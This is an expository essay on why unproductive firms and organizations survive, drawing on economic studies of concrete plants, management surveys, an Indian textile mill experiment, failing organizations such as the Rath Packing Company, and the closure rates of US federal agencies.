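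These results concern the quality of care and do not show that patients favour hospitals that provide it cheaply. Because Medicare pays, a hospital that gets excellent results at great expense can attract patients from one that spends less. Losing patients is also much less severe than closing, but it does reduce a hospital's income, whereas many public agencies lose no income when they perform badly.

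Chandra and colleagues take the similar spreads as a hint that health care faces more competition than economists had assumed. But the similarity could also mean that factories are almost as sheltered from competition as hospitals.

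## Product differences and local markets that keep customers from switching

An efficient plant can take customers from an inefficient rival only if they are willing to switch. Product substitutability, or how readily customers switch producers when relative prices change, is often low even for simple goods. Ice melts on a long journey, so an efficient ice plant can take few customers from a less efficient one 500 miles away. In his study of American industries, Syverson lists other obstacles. Customers may want a particular variety, or pay extra for a brand of bleach that is chemically identical to a cheaper one. They may also need fast delivery or prefer a supplier they have used for years.

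Some plants look inefficient because they make a different product. In *An Alternative Theory of the Plant Size Distribution With an Application to Trade*, Holmes and Stevens (2010) proposed that the large plants in an industry make standard goods while the small ones make custom or specialty goods. A workshop that builds kitchen cabinets to measure spends more hours on each cabinet than a factory that makes a single model, but the factory can't do the workshop's job more cheaply. The workshop may therefore not need protection, meaning anything that lets an organization survive when rivals could do the same work at lower cost.

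### The cutoff model

Large productivity gaps can last even if every firm pursues profit. Syverson shows why with a simple model in which labour is the only input that varies. A plant's profit is

profit = R(A, L, D) − wL − f

R is revenue, which depends on the plant's productivity A, its number of workers L, and industry conditions D, such as demand and the strength of rivals. The wage is w, and f is a fixed cost, such as rent, that the plant pays no matter how much it sells.

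Each extra worker adds less revenue than the one before, so a plant hires until one more worker would bring in only enough to cover the wage. More productive plants hire more workers and earn higher profits. Plants below the productivity level needed to break even, called the cutoff, would lose money, so they close.

The cutoff depends on how many firms enter. In the model, an entrant pays an entry cost that it cannot recover, only then learns how productive its plant is, and starts production only if its productivity is above the cutoff. Suppose entry costs $1 million, half of the entrants are productive enough to open, and those that open expect to earn $3 million each. A firm considering entry then expects to earn $1.5 million, which is more than the entry cost, so more firms enter and competition reduces profits. If half of the entrants still open, entry stops when those plants expect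 to earn $2 million each.

Growth eventually stops being profitable, so even the most productive plant doesn't take the whole market. If all plants sell identical goods, rising costs limit growth, for example when a plant near capacity has to pay overtime. If their products differ, demand limits it too, because a plant that cuts its price to attract rivals' customers also earns less from its existing ones. Suppose a bakery makes loaves for $1 each and sells 1,000 of them at $2. To sell 1,100, it would have to charge $1.90. The extra 100 loaves would cost $100 to make but raise revenue by only $90, so the bakery stays at 1,000. A rival that spends $1.80 on each loaf can keep the other customers. The better bakery may stop growing even sooner because its managers can oversee only so much.

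Syverson's study of American industries uses a more specific version of the model to show what happens when switching gets easier. Each plant has a constant cost per unit, c, and a number γ measures how hard it is to switch: a plant that cuts its price by a dollar sells 1/γ more units. If c* is the highest cost at which a plant can break even, his profit formula simplifies to

profit = √(f/γ) × (c* − c) + (c* − c)² / (4γ)

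A plant at the cutoff c* makes no profit, and plants with lower costs make more. When switching gets easier, γ falls and both terms grow, because efficient plants can win more customers with their lower prices. Entry would then be more profitable if c* stayed the same, so more firms enter, and prices fall until expected profit equals the entry cost again. The lower prices reduce c*, so the plants with the highest costs close and the minimum productivity needed to survive rises.

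The effect may be modest. If fixed costs are negligible and an entrant is equally likely to draw any cost from zero up to some maximum, its expected profit is proportional to c*³/γ. Customers would then have to become eight times as responsive to price to halve c*, the highest cost at which a plant can survive.

### How many sales a cost advantage wins

Economists often simplify this problem by assuming that demand has a constant elasticity of substitution, s. If one plant's price rises by 1% relative to another's, the number of units it sells falls by about s% relative to the other's. When each plant is small compared with the industry, its most profitable price is its unit cost multiplied by s/(s − 1). A plant with twice the cost therefore charges twice the price. Units sold are proportional to price^(−s), so revenue is proportional to price^(1 − s), and for any two plants

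revenue of stronger plant / revenue of weaker plant = (cost of weaker plant / cost of stronger plant)^(s − 1)

Suppose the weaker plant's costs are 1.92 times the stronger plant's, and the two plants together earn $8 million in revenue. A plant's profit before fixed costs is its revenue divided by s.

| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Stronger plant's revenue as a multiple of the weaker plant's | Weaker plant's revenue | Weaker plant's profit before fixed costs |
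|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.4 | $3.4 million | $2.2 million |
| 4 | 7 | $1.0 million | $250,000 |
| 10 | 355 | $22,000 | $2,000 |

Without fixed costs, the weaker plant would survive in all three cases because it makes a profit on every unit it sells, though at s = 10 it would be tiny. But if it has to pay $500,000 a year for its building and office staff, it loses $250,000 a year at s = 4 and closes. At s = 1.5, it still makes about $1.7 million a year.

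The ratio of 1.92 is only an illustration, because Syverson calculated it from revenue, and under this rule both plants would have the same revenue TFP. Correcting for errors reduces the measured gap to roughly 1.5. With a cost ratio of that size, the difference in revenue is smaller: the stronger plant has 3.4 times the weaker plant's revenue when s is 4, and 1.2 times when s is 1.5.

### Comparing industries

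If easier switching removes weak plants, industries with more substitutable products should have narrower productivity gaps and higher typical productivity. Syverson tested this on his 443 industries. He could not estimate s for each industry, so he used indirect measures. One was the value of an industry's goods per pound, which ranged from one cent to $150, since valuable goods are cheap to ship relative to their price. Another was an index of product variety, which was higher when an industry had many product lines of similar size that used different materials. He also included advertising spending as a share of sales, though advertising can either discourage switching by making customers loyal to a brand or encourage it by helping them find a better supplier.

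The results mostly fit the model. When value per pound was four times as high, median TFP was about 10% higher and the spread of TFP was narrower by about a fifth of a standard deviation. When product variety was one standard deviation higher, the spread was wider by a sixth to a fifth of a standard deviation and median TFP was 2–3% lower, though the latter difference could be due to chance. Industries that advertised more also tended to have a wider spread, which fits better with advertising building brand loyalty than with it informing customers. But the three measures together explained only 7–12% of the differences between industries in the spread of productivity.

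The result for value per pound is also weaker than it looks. Syverson divided each industry's log productivity gap by its median log TFP, which was higher in industries with more valuable goods. A larger divisor makes the gap look narrower even if it hasn't changed. A rough calculation from his averages suggests that, for a fourfold rise in value per pound, the gap itself narrowed by about 5% when he gave each plant its own weights for labour, capital and materials, and not at all when he gave every plant in an industry the same weights. The results for product variety do not have this problem.

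Syverson's model also predicts that high entry costs protect weak plants by discouraging new competitors. Productivity gaps were indeed wider in industries where a typical plant needed a lot of capital relative to the size of the market. High fixed costs should instead narrow the gaps. Industries with higher fixed costs did have narrower gaps in output per worker, but their gaps in TFP were, if anything, wider. Industries with more imports also tended to have wider gaps, although foreign competition should have forced their weakest plants to close. He suggests that foreign firms may have targeted industries with many weak producers, or that trade made the products more varied.

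### Ready-mixed concrete

Comparing local markets within one industry avoids many of the differences between industries as unlike as ice and aircraft. Ready-mixed concrete is well suited to this comparison because the product varies little and is not shipped far. A mixer truck has to unload before the concrete hardens, and a full load is worth only about $1,000. Syverson, in *Ready-Mixed Concrete*, reports that the average shipment in the product group that includes ready-mixed concrete travels 32 miles, compared with 546 miles for all goods. The United States therefore has hundreds of separate concrete markets. In 2005, the Atlanta area had 123 plants and the Fargo area had five.

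Builders can switch concrete suppliers more easily where plants are close together. In *Market Structure and Productivity*, Syverson (2004) found that markets with denser demand, and so more plants in a given area, had higher average productivity and a narrower spread. Their least productive plants were also more productive than those elsewhere. He attributed the differences in demand density to local construction. Builders buy nearly all ready-mixed concrete, but it accounts for only a few per cent of their costs, so cheap concrete is unlikely to cause a building boom.

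Prices followed a similar pattern. Syverson (2006), in *Prices, Spatial Competition, and Heterogenous Producers*, examined about 3,100 concrete plants and found lower average prices in denser markets. Competition between nearby plants would lower average prices even if all plants had the same costs, because it reduces margins. But the highest prices were also lower and prices varied less, as would be expected if the highest-cost plants were missing. Differences in input costs did not explain the pattern.

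These findings do not show that the inefficient plants shut down, because having close rivals might have made them more efficient instead. Syverson's model excludes this possibility by assuming that a plant's productivity never changes, although he acknowledged that both processes probably play a part.

In *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, Backus (2020) tried to separate the two using censuses of concrete plants from 1982, 1987 and 1992. He measured competition by the number of plants per square mile, and output in cubic yards so that price differences could not distort it. A very productive plant might discourage rivals from opening nearby, which would hide some of the benefit of competition. To avoid this, he used only the differences in density that he could predict from building permits and spending on roads. A one-standard-deviation increase in density, or about 2.3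 times as many plants per square mile, raised productivity by 3.98%.

Backus attributed 3.39 percentage points of this to plants becoming more productive, 0.34 to the closure of weak plants, and 0.25 to sales moving towards more productive plants. To get these figures, he modelled plants as learning how productive they are by operating and then deciding whether to stay open. He used the surviving plants' productivity at the previous census to estimate how productive they would be now without any direct effect of competition, and compared that with their actual productivity. The method assumes that a plant's own choices, such as investing in research, do not affect how its underlying productivity changes, which Backus concedes is a strong assumption.

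In another test, which relies on fewer assumptions, he found that competition raised the 90th percentile of plant productivity about as much as the 10th. If competition worked only by closing weak plants, it would raise the bottom of the range and leave the top unchanged. The result is good evidence that competition made plants more productive, though closures may also have contributed. Their estimated effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the margin of error extends to about 0.9 percentage points, more than a fifth of the total.

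Backus's estimates also imply that the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of productivity hardly changes with market density, whereas Syverson found a narrower spread in denser markets. Their results may differ because they measured demand differently. Syverson used construction employment, which Backus left out because it repeatedly failed his statistical checks. It may have failed because building activity also affects local wages and so distorts measured productivity.

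About a third of concrete plants disappear between one five-year census and the next, and Backus accepts that the less productive ones are more likely to close. But their risk of closing does not seem to rise much when they have more rivals nearby. The cutoff model still explains how plants with very different costs can coexist, but its prediction that easier switching drives out the worst of them has little support in the industry that seemed best suited to testing it. A plant may be inefficient partly because it has no close rivals, and it might improve rather than close if a rival opened nearby.

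Backus found only limited evidence on how plants improve. In denser markets, plants specialized more in concrete and used more managerial and other non-production hours per production hour. He suggests that managers who can observe competitors may more easily notice when their own workers are underperforming.

Personal ties may explain why nearby rivals take so few customers from weak plants. In the 1960s, the president of a cement company told the Federal Trade Commission that concrete firms built relationships with contractors over many years, and that a newcomer would lose money for three to five years while building its own. An efficient firm can avoid this delay by buying a rival. Syverson describes how firms that make both cement and concrete bought existing plants, cut those plants' output and replaced it with concrete from new plants closer to demand. He suggests they may have been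 paying for the customers. The owner of an inefficient plant can then sell those relationships instead of slowly losing them.

### Online trade and cheaper search

The internet should weaken the protection that expensive suppliers get when customers don't know about cheaper ones. In the earlier example, a rise in s from 1.5 to 4 would cut the weaker plant's share of the two plants' revenue from 42% to 12%. But a builder who can compare every concrete price in the country still can't buy from a plant 500 miles away. Online search can also help a specialist with high costs find enough customers to stay open.

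Broad statistics give little sign that weak producers have lost their protection. As online trade grew, productivity gaps among American factories widened and their employment responded less to productivity, the opposite of what easier switching should cause. The least productive shops also fell further behind. This evidence is indirect, because the gaps might have widened even more without the internet.

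Prices are easier to observe than productivity, but they leave the same ambiguity as in the concrete industry. Syverson cites several studies from the early 2000s that used price differences to infer how easily customers could switch, some of which looked at customers' internet access. If the highest prices fall when shoppers go online, the expensive sellers may have closed, become more efficient or accepted lower margins. To find out which, researchers would need to track individual sellers' costs and closures as their customers moved online.

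Better information about prices can even reduce competition. Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices buyers actually paid for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to make the market more competitive. Within a year, prices rose 15–20%, without any notable increase in material costs or construction. According to the research Syverson cites, the published figures made it easier for the concrete firms to coordinate their prices.

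## Why well-run firms do not grow enough to replace badly run ones

A well-run firm can take a weak rival's customers only if it can manage the extra work. Its owner can hire more workers and buy more machines, but has no more hours in the day to supervise them. Economists use the term "span of control" for how much one manager can oversee. If even good managers have a limited span, each one's firm does best at a certain size, and worse managers can serve the rest of the market.

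### A limit on attention

Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, attributes differences in firm size to differences in managerial talent. In his model, some people run firms and the rest work for them. A firm is one manager and the labour and capital that manager controls. More talented managers get more output from the same workers. As in the cutoff model, each extra worker adds less output than the one before, in this case because the manager has less attention to give each worker.

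If labour is the only input, a simple version is

revenue = x × n^θ

Here n is the number of workers and x is the manager's talent, expressed as the revenue the firm would earn with one worker. The exponent θ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how effective the manager's talent remains as the firm grows. The economist Luis Garicano explains that Lucas needed a power function like this one to match Gibrat's law of firm growth.

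Suppose θ is 0.5 and a worker costs $25,000 a year. A good manager, with x = $200,000, does best with 16 workers, who bring in $800,000 and cost $400,000. A 17th would bring in slightly less than the $25,000 he or she costs. A weak manager, with x = $100,000, does best with four workers, who bring in $200,000 and cost $100,000. The weak manager still earns $100,000, four times an employee's wage, and so has no reason to close. Only people with x below $50,000 would do better as employees.

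How much larger a better manager's firm is depends heavily on θ. A manager who is 50% more talented than another employs 2.25 times as many workers if θ is 0.5, but about 58 times as many if θ is 0.9. Lucas conceded that his model leaves out what managers actually do, so it cannot explain why their attention is limited or what would let it cover more workers.

Limited attention explains why weak managers stay in business, but not why measured productivity differs so much between firms. Both firms in the example bring in $50,000 per worker, because each manager hires until another worker would add only enough revenue to cover the wage. If something stopped the good manager at four workers, the firm would bring in $400,000, or $100,000 per worker, which is twice the weak firm's revenue per worker. Such a gap appears when good firms stop growing before they reach the size that suits their managers'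 talent.

### Scoring management

In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) tried to measure how well 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany were managed. Their team interviewed plant managers by telephone and scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as how it tracks production, sets targets, promotes people and deals with poor performers.

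The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring them, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' finances. The interviewers asked open questions and kept asking for examples until they could judge what a firm actually did. At 64 firms, a second interviewer spoke to a different manager, usually at another plant. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73, so they reflected something about the firm and not just who was on the phone.

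Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of management scores was associated with 3.2% to 7.5% higher productivity. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of total factor productivity was 32%, so Bloom and Van Reenen concluded that management scores account for 10% to 23% of it. The top of that range is too high because it comes from a comparison that ignores equipment and materials. Once they included these, the share was about 10% to 12%. However, errors in the scores lower the estimate, and the survey did not cover decisions such as pricing or which businesses to buy.

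The survey alone cannot show that good management raises productivity, since productive firms may have more money to spend on management. Bloom and Van Reenen tried to address this problem by using only the differences in management that they could predict from competition and family succession. The estimated effect became about five times as large, which Syverson reads as a sign that hidden factors play a modest role. But the method assumes that competition affects productivity only through management, which is doubtful because Backus found that concrete plants with more rivals nearby also specialized more.

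Better-managed firms grew only a little faster. After adjusting for industry, size and other differences, sales grew about 1.8 percentage points a year faster at a firm at the 75th percentile of management scores than at one at the 25th. At that rate, well-managed firms would take about 120 years to grow from 50% of a market to 90%.

About 7% of the firms scored two or less, which meant very limited monitoring, poor targets and only basic control of the shop floor. Weak competition was common among these firms, and so were family owners who had passed control to the eldest son. Among firms that had many competitors and had not passed control this way, 2.9% scored two or less, compared with 9.7% of the rest.

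Family ownership did no harm by itself. Firms that picked a chief executive from the whole family were about as well managed as others, and family firms that hired an outsider were, if anything, slightly better managed. Passing control to the eldest son leaves only one candidate, who may also work less hard at school or early in his career if he knows he will get the job. About 15% of the French and British firms chose their chief executive this way, compared with 3% of the American and German ones. Firms that do this may also be old-fashioned in other ways, although the pattern remained after adjusting for the ages of the firm and its chief executive.

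Bloom and Van Reenen, like Backus, found only weak signs that competition works by closing badly run firms. Management scores varied somewhat less in more competitive industries, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### Growth by buying plants

Good managers can also expand by taking over other firms' plants. *Management and Firm Dynamism* (Sadun, Schuh and colleagues, 2025) combined Census Bureau surveys of management, each covering about 32,000 American factories, with records of openings, closures and changes of owner. Better-managed firms opened, bought, closed and sold more plants for their size, and on balance they expanded. Their new plants started out better managed than other firms' new plants, and the plants they bought improved in management, productivity and sales.

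Firms can transfer good management to a second site, at least in the United States. In Sadun and colleagues' model, a ban on mergers and acquisitions would lower GDP by about 15%. This figure depends on their assumption that talented top managers can also buy, sell, open and close plants more cheaply. Firms open new plants slowly. Over five years, a firm's openings typically equaled 1% to 4% of the plants it already owned.

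In the same research, differences in management account for about 20% of the productivity gaps between the United States and other countries. The estimate was about 30% in an earlier version by Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen. A quarter of the American lead in management arises because better-managed firms in other countries are not as large relative to their rivals as they are in the United States. This matters most in comparisons with other rich countries. In poorer countries, the typical firm's management explains more of the gap.

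### An experiment in Indian textile mills

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on the effect of management at 28 plants belonging to 17 firms that weave cotton cloth in western India. The firms averaged about 270 employees, which put them among the largest 1% of Indian manufacturers. Plants chosen at random received five months of free help from an international consulting firm, which spent the first month diagnosing problems and the other four helping managers fix them. The control plants received only the diagnosis.

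The consultants focused on 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories. They had workers maintain the looms on a schedule, write down why machines broke, and record defects in the cloth so that managers could trace them to a shift, loom or design. They also had the yarn bagged to stop it rotting and sorted onto labelled shelves. In a policy brief with the same title, Bloom (2011) reported that defects fell by 50% and inventories by 40%.

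The 2011 paper estimated that productivity rose by 11% and annual profit by about $230,000. The version published in 2013 put the productivity gain at 17% in the first year and found that the firms that received the consulting opened more plants within three years. The consulting would have cost perhaps $250,000 at commercial rates, so it would have paid for itself in a little over a year.

These gains are large for basic housekeeping, but small compared with the productivity differences between Indian firms. Syverson cites research in which the average ratio of TFP between firms at the 90th and 10th percentiles in India was over 5. A 17% improvement would close about a tenth of that gap in log terms, which is close to the share that management scores accounted for in the survey of richer countries.

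The experiment was also small. Only 17 of the 66 firms the consultants approached agreed to take part. The volunteers resembled the other firms in size and management scores, and the researchers had about 100 weeks of data on each plant, which helps separate the effect from ordinary fluctuations. Still, 17 firms from one industry in two towns are a narrow basis for conclusions about India.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, revisited the plants nine years after the experiment. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they were still much better managed than the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. Firms often said they had dropped practices because managers had left or directors lacked time.

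### Why the mills were badly run, and the better ones small

Bloom and colleagues think lack of information was the main reason the owners had not adopted these profitable practices. Some had never heard of them. Others saw no need for quality control because their cloth was as good as that of other local firms. That comparison is misleading where most mills are badly run. Owners who turned down the free consulting usually said they didn't need help, or that their senior managers could not spare a day a week for it.

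Competition did not correct the owners' mistake, partly because the better mills could not grow enough to take customers from the worse ones. Families owned all the firms, and the owner's relatives held every senior position. One owner of a well-run mill told the researchers that he could not expand because he had "no sons, no brothers". Bloom attributes the reliance on relatives to India's overburdened courts. An owner whose manager steals from the firm has little hope of a prosecution, so hiring a brother or staying small is safer. New competitors also had trouble raising money, and tariffs kept out imports.

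The idea that the supply of male relatives limits growth has less support than the productivity results. It rests on what owners told the researchers and on the fact that no firm had an outsider in a senior position, but some families may prefer to keep control. The experiment provides some further evidence, because owners gave plant managers more say over hiring, investment and pay once the mills kept proper records. Delegating was less risky when owners could check what managers were doing. The later opening of new plants also fits the idea, although higher profits could have paid for those plants even if owners trusted their managers no more than before.

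### Delegation and the survival of weak firms

In *Lack of Selection and Limits to Delegation*, Akcigit, Alp and Peters (2020) modeled how reluctance to delegate affects a whole economy. Each entrepreneur in the model has a fixed amount of time, so an owner with five products can give each only a fifth of the attention that a single product would get. Hiring outside managers helps, but how much depends on how well delegation works in the country. Where it works badly, owners who could expand choose to stay small, so they take little business from stagnant firms, and those firms survive longer.

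The researchers fitted the model to data on plants in the United States and India and estimated that obstacles to delegation account for 11% of the difference in income per head between the two countries. The obstacles also make Indian firms smaller, but they would do much more damage in the United States, where firms are larger and depend more on outside managers. A workshop with three employees and no prospect of growth gains little from easier delegation because it does not need an outside manager.

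The estimate relies heavily on the textile experiment. In an earlier version of the paper, Akcigit and colleagues reported that their model could reproduce the experiment's results. In the later version, they used those results to set key parameters, so the model's agreement with them is no longer an independent test. The mills were also far larger than most Indian producers, and the consultants changed the mills' practices without supplying outside managers. The estimate therefore extrapolates a long way, from the effect of better practices in a few large mills to the effect of easier delegation in millions of small firms.

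Family management also cannot explain much of the productivity gap among American factories. Only 7% of the American firms in Bloom and Van Reenen's survey had a chief executive from the second or a later generation of the family that owned the most shares.

Where a shortage of managers holds good firms back, cheap and trustworthy management would expose weak firms to stronger competition. In the earlier example, the good manager earned $400,000 and the weak one $100,000. Suppose the good manager could open more branches, each as well run as the original, by paying someone $40,000 a year to run each one. The good manager would keep opening branches until each earned only $40,000 before that salary. The new branches would push wages up or prices down, reducing both firms' profits in the same proportion. The weak firm would then earn $10,000, less than its owner could make as an employee, and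 would close. The argument is the same whether the added managers are people or AI systems, provided owners can rely on them.

But weak firms might buy the same help. The consultants in India improved badly run mills without changing their owners, and a mill that catches up need not close. Akcigit and colleagues' comparison of the two countries also suggests that easier delegation should help firms grow most where they face few other obstacles. For example, an owner with no sons or brothers could hire a reliable manager but would still need money for looms.

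## Permanently failing organizations and long-lived government agencies

A firm that loses customers to a better rival closes only if its owners decide to close it or its creditors force them to, and people who depend on the firm may be able to prevent this. The cutoff model leaves these people out because it assumes that a plant that can't break even shuts down automatically. In *Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989), the sociologists Meyer and Zucker made the people who depend on an organization the main explanation for why bad organizations last. They call an organization permanently failing if it persists without achieving its stated goals.

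### How dependents keep an organization open

Meyer and Zucker distinguish an organization's performance (how well it achieves its goals) from its persistence (whether it continues to exist). Persistence depends on performance, as economists usually expect, but also on people who have little stake in performance. Owners want a return on their money and can move it elsewhere. Managers want salaries, workers want jobs close to home, regular customers want deliveries to continue, and towns want tax revenue. These dependents can get what they want as long as the organization exists, even if it performs poorly.

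While an organization prospers, its owners and dependents both want it to continue. When performance falls, the owners consider selling or closing it, and the dependents have a reason to resist. The dependents may also gain the power to do so, because owners of a nearly worthless firm have little reason to fight for control and may hand it over in exchange for wage cuts. As Ragsdale summarizes it in *Are we a sector defined by our permanently failing organizations?* (2012), managers and other dependents gather power and use it to keep the organization alive at a low level of performance.

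The dependents could use the same power to improve the organization, but improvement is often risky. Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year, and a reform is equally likely to raise this to $3 million or to ruin the firm. Expected profit would rise to $1.5 million, so an owner with money in many firms would go ahead. A manager who earns $80,000 there and could earn $50,000 elsewhere is better off without the reform, since the manager gains nothing if it works and loses $30,000 a year if it fails.

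The owner could fix this by offering the manager a bonus of more than $30,000 a year for success, which is small compared with an extra $2 million in profit. So Meyer and Zucker's argument needs a reason why owners don't pay the dependents to accept reform. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015), a survey of the economics of organizations, uses a model in which a coalition inside the organization blocks a new technology and contracts are incomplete, meaning that they can't cover every eventuality. This makes it hard to buy off opponents. An owner may promise workers a share of the gains from new machines, but once the machines are running, the workers may be unable to make the owner pay. Garicano and Rayo's examples of resistance to change include the New York Stock Exchange's inability to introduce electronic trading and established airlines' failure to develop low-cost subsidiaries.

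### A meatpacker and a newspaper

The Rath Packing Company of Waterloo, Iowa, fits the argument closely. According to Iowa State University's history of the company, its profits suffered from 1960 onwards as Americans ate less pork. By the mid-1970s its four-storey plant was 50 years old and obsolete, because newer plants ran continually moving lines on a single level. Rath's workers were also older than the industry average, so their wages and benefits cost more. In 1979, employees learned that Rath was heading for bankruptcy. The next year their union negotiated a deal that gave employees control of the board in return for cuts in pay and benefits.

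The workers then kept the plant open at their own expense. Midwesterner (2020) describes how they gave up wages and raises and some turned down other jobs. They also sold $100 buttons to raise money for the company. The company lost money every year from 1981 to 1983, and by January 1985 it was in bankruptcy court. *Ailing Rath Seeks Way to Salvage What's Left*, a 1985 report in the Los Angeles Times, describes more than 100 workers filling the courtroom to hear the rescue proposals. One proposal called for workers to invest millions more to reopen the plant. Rath's president proposed selling a plant in a nearby town and keeping about 500 jobs in Waterloo. The company closed for good later that year.

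The dependents' power kept Rath going for about five more years. It is less clear that they avoided risky reform, as the theory predicts they would. With its losses, Rath could hardly have borrowed the money for a modern plant, so bolder managers might have been stuck in the old building too.

The Los Angeles Herald Examiner declined for longer, and its owner seems to have mattered more to its survival than its dependents did. The Columbia Journalism Review published an article on its decline in 1977, and the paper closed on 2 November 1989 after years of heavy losses (Los Angeles Times, *Remembering That Other Great Daily*). Its owner, Hearst, was able to get rid of newspapers when it wanted to, and had sold a money-losing paper in Boston in 1982 and closed another in Baltimore in 1986 (Los Angeles Times, 1989). A columnist in the American Journalism Review suspected that Hearst kept such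 papers open out of respect for journalism and family tradition. If so, the owner valued the paper's existence, and Meyer and Zucker's contrast between owners who want results and dependents who want survival does not hold here.

Two cases cannot show how common permanently failing organizations are. Garicano and Rayo treat their own cases as parables, because hindsight makes failure look predictable and writers can pick the stories that suit them. Rath and the Herald Examiner also both eventually closed, so "permanently" is an exaggeration.

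### Failing by whose goals?

Rath failed as an investment, but for a middle-aged meatpacker with poor prospects elsewhere, five more years of work may well have been worth a pay cut. Whether an organization is failing depends on whose goals one uses, and Meyer and Zucker's definition uses the organization's stated goals.

Whether an organization meets its stated goals can be a poor guide to its efficiency. A charity that sets out to end homelessness and runs one clean, cheap shelter misses its goal every year, even if nobody could run the shelter for less. It is permanently failing but needs no protection from more efficient rivals. Conversely, many of the Indian mill owners were content with cloth as good as their neighbours', so their mills met their goals while wasting a good deal of yarn and labour.

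Ragsdale, who writes about arts organizations, thinks they are especially prone to permanent failure because they have no legal owners, their goals are hard to measure, and newcomers struggle to raise the money to challenge established institutions. Her main example is Traveling Jewish Theater, which closed rather than go on as a permanently failing organization. The company existed to create original work with artists at its centre, but some funders and consultants told it that paying those artists a living wage was unrealistic. Its members concluded that it could survive only by staging plays that many other companies could do just as well. A count of closures would include this one as a failure, although the members chose it over keeping the company alive without its original purpose.

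The theory can also become circular. If an unprofitable firm stays open, a researcher can always find somebody who depended on it and infer that they had the power to save it. If it closes, the researcher can infer that they lacked that power. To avoid this, the researcher would have to measure the dependents' power in advance, for instance by their votes on the board or the firm's share of local jobs. The theory predicts that among equally unprofitable firms, those with more powerful dependents last longer.

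The German political scientist Wolfgang Seibel, in work on what he called "successful failure", gave another reason why the people paying for a failing organization may not object. A government must be seen to address some problems, such as domestic violence, that it doesn't know how to solve. Funding a small charity shows concern at low cost. A careful evaluation of the charity would show that the problem is as bad as ever, so both the funder and the charity have a reason to avoid one. This explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from ordinary neglect, since evaluation costs money and many funders skip it even when they would welcome the results. Better evidence would come from funders who turned down an evaluation that someone else had offered to pay for.

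### Owners with nowhere better to go

In a small firm, the owner is often the person who most depends on it. Gimeno, Folta and colleagues (1997), in *Survival of the fittest?*, asked why some firms survive when others with the same economic performance do not. They proposed that each firm has its own threshold of performance, below which its owner gives up. The threshold depends on what else the owner could earn, how much the owner enjoys running the business, and how costly it would be to change occupation. Roughly,

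threshold = earnings in the best alternative job − value of enjoying the business − cost of switching

Suppose one shopkeeper could earn $60,000 elsewhere, values running the shop at $10,000 a year, and would lose the equivalent of $5,000 a year by retraining. The shopkeeper's threshold for staying open is then $45,000. A second shopkeeper differs only in having a best alternative job that pays $30,000, so the threshold is $15,000. If both shops earn $40,000, the first closes and the second stays open.

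Gimeno and colleagues found strong support for this model among 1,547 entrepreneurs who had started businesses in the United States. Their approach is less open to the charge of circularity because a researcher can often judge an owner's job prospects without knowing whether the firm survived, though enjoyment is harder to measure independently.

In Lucas's model of managers, everyone can earn the same wage as an employee, so the least talented managers give up. If talented people can also earn more elsewhere, some of them will close businesses that less talented owners would have kept open. Survival then partly selects for owners with poor alternatives. Poor alternatives may also keep self-employed producers in business on very low incomes.

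### How often government agencies close

People depend on government agencies, no owner can sell them, and bad work often doesn't reduce their income, so one might expect them to be the most permanent of failing organizations. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by checking which American federal organizations of 1923 still existed in 1973. Only about 15% had disappeared. That is about 0.3% a year, and at that rate half would still exist after two centuries.

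By contrast, Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 251 of the 426 federal agencies created from 1946 onwards had ended by 1997. The paper gives this share as 62%, and later work repeats that figure, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports.

Much of the difference comes from which agencies each researcher counted. Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed any that opened and closed in between. Suppose a government starts with 100 agencies and creates 300 more over the next fifty years, and that 15 of the original agencies and 180 of the new ones close in that time. Kaufman's method would find that 15% of the original agencies had closed, but it would miss the 180 other closures, which bring the total to 195 of all 400 agencies, or 49%.

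Kaufman's agencies were also unusually secure. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, point out that many carried out core functions of the state, and that Kaufman admitted a heavy bias towards continuity. He studied only agencies in executive departments, which may be safer than independent ones. Lewis's sample is biased the other way, because it leaves out every agency that had already lasted for decades by 1946. Boin and colleagues mistakenly describe his 426 agencies as ones that existed in 1946, which makes the two studies seem much more comparable than they are.

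Boin and colleagues studied a third group, the 63 federal organizations that date from the early New Deal under President Franklin Roosevelt (1933 to 1936). By 2007, 47 of them no longer existed. Just over half lasted no more than 12 years, but nearly a third lasted at least 50.

This pattern might arise because agencies become safer as they age and win supporters, or because some agencies are fragile from the start and close early. Suppose half of all new agencies face a 10% risk of closure each year and the other half a 1% risk. In the first year, 5.5% close. After twenty years, most of the fragile agencies have closed, and the yearly rate among the survivors is 2.2%, although no agency has become safer. Kaufman's old agencies would then seem very long-lived and Lewis's young ones short-lived, even if neither researcher had made counting errors.

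### What counts as the end of an agency

Many agencies that end hand their work to another agency. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions. The Agricultural Stabilization and Conservation Service ended in 1994, and the Consolidated Farm Service Agency took over its functions, according to the *United States Government Manual*, from which Lewis compiled his list. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it and all its functions disappeared, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He did not count agencies that only changed their name or moved intact into a larger body.

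Other researchers define the end of an organization differently. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) reviewed twelve studies in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*. Most reported the share of organizations that had ended, which ranged from 37% to 75%. Researchers who study how far politicians control the bureaucracy count almost any restructuring as an ending, because each one is a political decision. Even a new name can count, such as the one the Dutch government gave its air traffic service in 1998. Those more interested in the organization's own history tend to count it as alive until it disappears altogether.

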